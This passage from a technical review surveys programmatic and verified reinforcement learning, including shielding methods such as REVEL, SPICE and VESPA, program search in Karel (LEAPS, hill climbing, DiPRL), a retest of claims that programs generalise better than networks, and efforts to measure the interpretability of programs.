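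Another reviewer asked whether a very large penalty for unsafe states would work as well. It would not, because a learner that discovers penalties by experience has to enter an unsafe state at least once to learn that it is penalized. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) rated the paper a borderline accept and gave the time needed to update the policy as the reviewers' main remaining concern.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielding in general still sees limited use because building the models takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. To address this, the paper offers a more convenient tool, with ready-made models for small grid worlds.

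### SPICE: learning the model

Two years after REVEL, three of its four authors replaced its hand-written model of the environment with a learned one. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, which learns the model from the agent's own experience and uses it to compute a shield at every step.

A weakest precondition is the loosest condition on the present that guarantees a given condition later. If x + 1 must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. SPICE approximates its learned model near the current state with a linear model that includes an allowance for error. It then works backwards from the requirement that the next few states all be safe to get a condition on the next few actions. Finally, it picks the permitted first action closest to the network's output.

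In the paper's example, a car travels at 0.9 and the speed limit is 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration, plus an error of up to 0.01. Looking two steps ahead and assuming the worst error both times, SPICE arrives at two conditions:

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1,

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the network chooses a₀ = 1, SPICE reduces it to 0.8. (This assumes that the car cannot brake on the second step. If it could, 0.9 would be allowed.)

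Anderson and colleagues reused REVEL's ten tasks and counted safety violations during training. CSC-MBPO, the stronger of the two competing methods, uses a neural network to predict whether an action is dangerous.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
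| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |

On the four remaining tasks, which involve driving along roads, SPICE had the fewest violations or tied at zero. On average, it had 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO and 73 per cent fewer than CSC-MBPO, though CSC-MBPO was safer on three tasks. SPICE's linear approximation is sometimes poor, and because SPICE looks only a few steps ahead, it can miss a danger that develops slowly.

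SPICE still violated safety about 4,600 times over the ten tasks, while REVEL never did. SPICE's guarantee is only statistical. If the learned model is wrong with probability δ at each step, the agent is still safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ, for any i within the planning horizon. With δ at 1 per cent, this bound is about 95 per cent after five steps. The guarantee doesn't cover the first round of training, because SPICE has no model yet.

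SPICE owes a good deal to Verma's papers. Anderson and colleagues analyse it as mirror descent, following PROPEL and REVEL, and bound its regret by

O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ + ε_m + ε_π).

The terms up to β have the same form as those in PROPEL's bound. Among the new terms, ζ is how often the shield changes the network's action, and L is how sharply the reward can vary between policies. The last two measure the model's error and the mismatch between the policy that gathered the data and the policy in training. But there is no longer a symbolic policy that a person could read, because a solver computes the shield's action each time.

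### VESPA: repairing a decision tree

The connection is looser in *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), which repairs decision-tree policies that fail verification. Decision trees are convenient to verify because they divide the states into boxes with one action each. VESPA takes the box of all starting states, cuts it along the tree's boundaries, works out where each piece could go next, and repeats. If no piece becomes unsafe within 200 steps, VESPA has proved the tree safe for that long. If one does, VESPA traces it back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there, to train the tree on the cases it got wrong.

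On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Without the traced-back starting points, the same loop reached 85.2 and needed ten rounds to achieve what VESPA achieved in two. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The trees' average score on the task also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

VESPA did better on MountainCar, ending with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs. The loop without the traced-back starts did so in 46, so most of the improvement came from the extra training and checking. "Safe" has an unusual meaning here: the car provably reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position.

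The most useful result may be that testing can miss rare failures. König and colleagues examined a CartPole decision tree made with VIPER that had a nearly perfect average score. It failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a thousand test runs would almost certainly have shown no failures.

König and colleagues cite REVEL as an example of shielding and contrast it with their own method, VESPA. A shield must stay in place after training, whereas VESPA changes the policy itself. Like REVEL, VESPA requires known dynamics. They appear to cite PIRL only as a source for the 200-step limit on episodes, so calling VESPA a descendant of PIRL would overstate the connection.

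### How AI safety researchers read the work

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who used to work on programming languages, made REVEL a highlight of his Alignment Newsletter. He especially liked that REVEL fits the shield to the current policy. In his view, machine learning scales so well partly because a learner deals with only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a shield that had to be correct for every input would lose that advantage. REVEL's shields have to work only in the states the learned policies reach.

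He sees fuzzy specifications as the real challenge in applying formal verification to AI alignment. It is easy to specify that a cart must stay between −1 and 1, but nobody knows how to specify that an assistant must not mislead its user. Rohin Shah suggests that human feedback could establish the invariant and extend it over time, like a growing whitelist of states the policy may visit, so that nobody would have to define safety completely at the start.

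Human feedback could replace the specification, but the worst-case model would be as hard to write as before. People's approval of a set of states doesn't make the set an invariant. Somebody still has to prove that the shield can keep the agent inside it, and that proof requires the model.

Rohin Shah also cites a pendulum program produced by Zhu and colleagues' method as a reminder that a policy isn't automatically interpretable just because it is a program. The REVEL paper warns that formal guarantees can give false assurance. In the cart example, suppose the invariant is [−1, 1], the cart is at 0.6 and the network chooses +0.3, which the rule allows. If the wind is actually as strong as 0.2, the cart can end up at 1.1, and an engineer who trusted the proof may have removed other safeguards.

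In 2024, some AI safety researchers proposed a much more ambitious use of the same methods, called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. REVEL has a small version of each in its worst-case model, its set of unsafe states and its proof of the invariant. This resemblance isn't evidence that REVEL influenced the agenda, since formal verification generally works this way and Fulton and Platzer had all three parts before REVEL. REVEL's model of cruise control needs little more than limits on braking and acceleration, while guaranteed safe AI needs a model of everything outside the AI system that its actions could harm.

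## LEAPS and later programs, and a retest of the claim that they generalise better

The car programs from PIRL and PROPEL run from scratch at every step, reading a few recent sensor values and computing one command. That works for following a centre line, but a task like "keep climbing until you reach the marker" needs a loop, and the car language has none. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out to learn programs with loops from reward alone. Their system, LEAPS, shares PIRL's goal of finding the highest-scoring program in a small readable language. It doesn't use a neural teacher, and it also drops the sketch because, in their view, Verma's programs depend on templates that somebody must design for each task.

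### How LEAPS finds a program

LEAPS writes programs for Karel, a simple grid world that began as a way to teach programming. A robot can move, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. It can sense whether the squares ahead and to either side are clear, and whether there is a marker on its own square. A program that climbs a staircase with a marker at the top fits in two lines:

```
while there is no marker here:
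    turn left, move, turn right, move
```

Since a program's behaviour doesn't vary smoothly with its text, LEAPS tries to build a space in which neighbouring programs behave alike:

1. Generate 50,000 random programs from the grammar, without any task in mind. They average 18 symbols.
2. Train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a program into a list of 256 numbers and the other turns the list back into a program. Two extra training signals push programs that behave alike closer together. One runs the original and the reconstructed program from the same starting grids and gives credit for every step before their actions first differ. The other trains a further network to predict a program's actions from its 256 numbers.
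3. For a given task, draw a batch of points from this space, decode them into programs and run them. Centre the next batch on the points that earned the most reward, and repeat.

The extra signals are there because "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" look different but do the same thing. They helped only a little, raising the match between neighbouring test programs from 0.22 to 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical behaviour.

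LEAPS equalled or beat every neural policy on five of six tasks, but it scored a perfect 1.00 on only two of them, StairClimber and Maze. On Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every square, it scored 0.45 and the best network scored 0.90.

The programs' transfer to larger grids drew attention. Trivedi and colleagues took programs learned on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and ran them on 100×100 grids, where the StairClimber and Maze programs still scored 1.00. The main neural policy scored 0.00 on both tasks, but that score doesn't measure transfer. The policy takes the whole grid as input, so its input size changes with the grid, and Trivedi and colleagues had to train it from scratch at the larger size. A better comparison is their fully convolutional network, which accepts grids of any size. Its score fell from 1.00 to −0.20 on StairClimber and from 0.97 to 0.01 on Maze.

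### Searching the programs directly

LEAPS has trouble with programs more complex than those in its random training set. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to build larger programs from several decoded ones. This hierarchical version solved all six original tasks, and the paper added four harder ones.

A year later, *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) suggested that the learned space might not be needed. It tried plain hill climbing on the programs themselves. The search starts from a random program, makes 250 variants by deleting a part and regrowing it from the grammar, and moves to a variant that earns more reward. When no variant does, it restarts from another random program. NDPS made its variants in much the same way in 2018, but judged them by how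 well they copied a network.

Hill climbing also solved all six original tasks. Its average scores on the harder four were higher than those of both LEAPS systems:

| Task | LEAPS | Hierarchical LEAPS | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

In DoorKey the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal there. Both LEAPS systems stopped at the first reward. The learned space contained better programs, but the search never reached them. Carvalho and colleagues found that a small change to a program's text preserves its behaviour about as well as a small step in the learned space, and that searching the text is less likely to get stuck.

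They describe Verma's programs as tree-like and without internal state, whereas a Karel program keeps track of which line it has reached. Karel programs also contain almost no numbers apart from repeat counts, while the car's accelerator program needs constants like 48.79 to work. Their hill-climbing result in Karel therefore doesn't show that NDPS could have worked without its teacher.

Some later evidence suggests that a teacher isn't always necessary, even when a program has constants to tune. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) learn programs that choose which of five standard factory rules, such as "shortest job first", to apply next. Like NDPS, they vary the program's structure and tune its constants by Bayesian optimisation. Unlike NDPS, as they note, they judge each program by the finished schedule rather than by its agreement with a teacher. With only 100 practice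 runs, their programs produced better schedules than the standard rules and the neural methods they tested.

### Gradients and coding agents

The same three researchers have found a way to use gradient descent on program structure. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, object that local search like PIRL's discards the experience it gathers while testing each program, and that copying a network can lose performance. Their system can use gradient descent because it trains a smoothly changing blend of all the programs the language allows up to a certain depth, each with its own probability.

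At the end, somebody has to pick one program from the blend. An earlier system, π-PRL, simply took the likeliest one, which could discard branches that the policy relied on. DiPRL avoids this by penalising the entropy

H = −Σ p_d log p_d,

where p_d is the probability that the program has depth d. (In this language, each depth allows only one program shape.) H is zero when one shape has all the probability. Hu and colleagues prove that picking the likeliest program discards at most a share H of the blend, so an entropy of 0.01 means losing no more than 1 per cent.

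On the DoorKey task, π-PRL's blend scored 0.63. The program picked from it scored 0.32, and further training raised that to 0.66. DiPRL scored 0.95, close to the 0.97 of PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies. On a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, π-PRL's blend scored 363, but the program picked from it scored −506 and reached only −224 after further training. DiPRL scored 220 and PPO −657. These are averages over three runs, so the smaller differences don't mean much. On CartPole, where NDPS had missed the pass mark, DiPRL found a program that gets the maximum score with a single if-then-else.

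*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with exhaustive search. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, writes a policy with a hole in it. A symbolic search then fills the hole with every expression up to a set size, plays the game with each, and returns the best. The agent keeps the result or changes the surrounding program. The policy with a hole is a sketch in the sense used earlier, but the agent writes it instead of a person.

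Each method ran for 20 minutes on each of 14 games, which range from mowing a lawn to football. The coding agent alone averaged 0.76 times the score of the search alone, and the combination averaged 1.23 times. The agent alone tested about 540 policies per game, compared with two million for the search. It often settled on a narrow idea too early.

PPO scored higher on average than any of the program methods, mainly because of two games, one of which rewards pressing a button faster than the program language allows. The combined method still beat PPO in ten games, lost in three and tied in one. But each score is the worst result over several random levels, which penalises erratic policies. In one game, PPO's worst score was 595 and its average was 3,031.

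Gumin and colleagues contrast their approach with PIRL, which needs a language expressive enough to imitate its neural teacher. They also note that Verma's racing language was designed for a single task, while theirs covers all 14 games. But their language contains only one number, 2.5, so it could not express PIRL's car controllers.

### Retesting the networks

Most of these papers repeat the claim that programs cope with unfamiliar situations better than networks do. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined the experiments behind it from PIRL, PROPEL, LEAPS and a 2020 paper by Jeevana Inala and others on parking. They suspected that the networks had failed because of how they were trained.

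In TORCS they changed only the reward, to

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|p|,

which is essentially the 2018 reward, with the same symbols and a new weight β on speed along the track. They set β to 0.5 instead of 1. Suppose the car is parallel to the track and 0.6 of the way from the centre to the edge. The original reward is 0.4V, so driving faster still pays. The new one is −0.1V, so it pays to slow down.

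The table gives lap times. "Original" and "cautious" are networks trained with the two rewards. The percentages are the share of cautious networks that finished an unseen track. G-Track-1 appears as CG-Speedway-1 in the 2018 paper.

| Track | NDPS program | Original | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (69%) |
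| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages exclude the majority of networks, which never learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 seeds learned G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the two perfect scores are based on four networks. Across all seeds, about 30 per cent of training runs produced a network that could finish a given unseen track. Networks can therefore generalise to unseen tracks, but this training does not reliably produce ones that do.

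Slower driving explains the Aalborg results well. The cautious networks were slower than the original ones, though still faster than the program, and they finished both new tracks. Slower driving explains the G-Track-1 results less well. The program was only seven seconds slower there than the network that crashed on other tracks, yet it transferred with all three seeds. The networks had to slow down much more, and some still crashed. Three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion, but something besides speed may have helped the program, perhaps its use of only two sensors, compared with the network's 29.

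In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues gave the network the same few local tests that the programs use, plus its own last action, instead of the whole grid. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can sense the same surroundings as one going down. Trivedi and colleagues had already tried a network with local tests, but gave it an LSTM, a form of memory that is harder to train. Each entry below gives the score on the small grid, then on the 100×100 grid.

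| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| Network with LSTM | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| Simple network with last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat LEAPS everywhere. A robot that sees only its neighbouring squares has to learn something like "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. So the programs' advantage in Karel came largely from the restricted view that the language gave them, and a network can be given the same view. LEAPS is no longer the best way to find Karel programs, so this result doesn't settle how good they can be. Hill climbing solves all five of these tasks on small grids, and its programs would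 be a stronger baseline on the large ones.

The parking task had no clear winner. A car has to leave a space between two others, and the test spaces are tighter than those in training. Inala's programs succeeded in 26 per cent of training attempts and 16 per cent of test attempts, while the networks' success rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent. The networks did slightly better on the test, but two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

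Rajabpour and colleagues blame the benchmarks rather than the programs, because tasks that a suitably trained network can also solve can't show what programs add. They propose tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks struggle to learn. Their example, SparseMaze, is a grid with few walls, so the agent often has no wall to follow and must remember where it has been to find the shortest path. They used FunSearch, a method that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that uses a queue, which scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 grids. A network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

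This is weak evidence for their point, because it is a single run and breadth-first search very probably appeared many times in the language model's training data. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can "jump around" between distant squares, which a robot in a maze cannot do. The network failed on the small grid too, so the experiment compares how well the two methods learn rather than how well they generalise. The retest makes a good case that the old comparisons were unfair to networks, but the claim that programs would win on better benchmarks is still mostly a proposal.

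### Measuring whether people can read the programs

Interpretability is another advantage claimed for programs, but researchers have tested it much less than generalisation. Trivedi and colleagues asked three people who had programming experience but did not know Karel to improve three faulty LEAPS programs. With at most five changes per program, the participants raised the reward by 125 per cent on average. One program was readable but made little sense, because it had the robot turn right more than twenty times in a row. A participant solved the task by replacing some of these turns with a loop that repeats four times, each time walking nine squares, putting down a marker and turning. The participants could evidently read and repair the code, but three people is a very small sample.

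Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, look for a way to measure interpretability without human readers. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small networks, and rewrote each as plain step-by-step Python. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. A large decision tree can do well on time but badly on size, because each decision follows only one path through it.

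No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and interpretability on every task, and simpler policies sometimes earned more reward. But the two interpretability metrics measure only effort, so PIRL's accelerator program would score well on both even though its constants are unexplained.

Kohler and colleagues also mention a method by Bashir and others that asks a language model to explain a program and uses the model's uncertainty as the measure, but they consider it too slow for large experiments. Tests with people remain rare. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on LEAPS's 50,000 programs. They roughly matched LEAPS's scores while trying fewer than 70 programs per task, but have not yet studied whether players understand the results. Hu and colleagues also leave a human evaluation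 of DiPRL's programs to future work.
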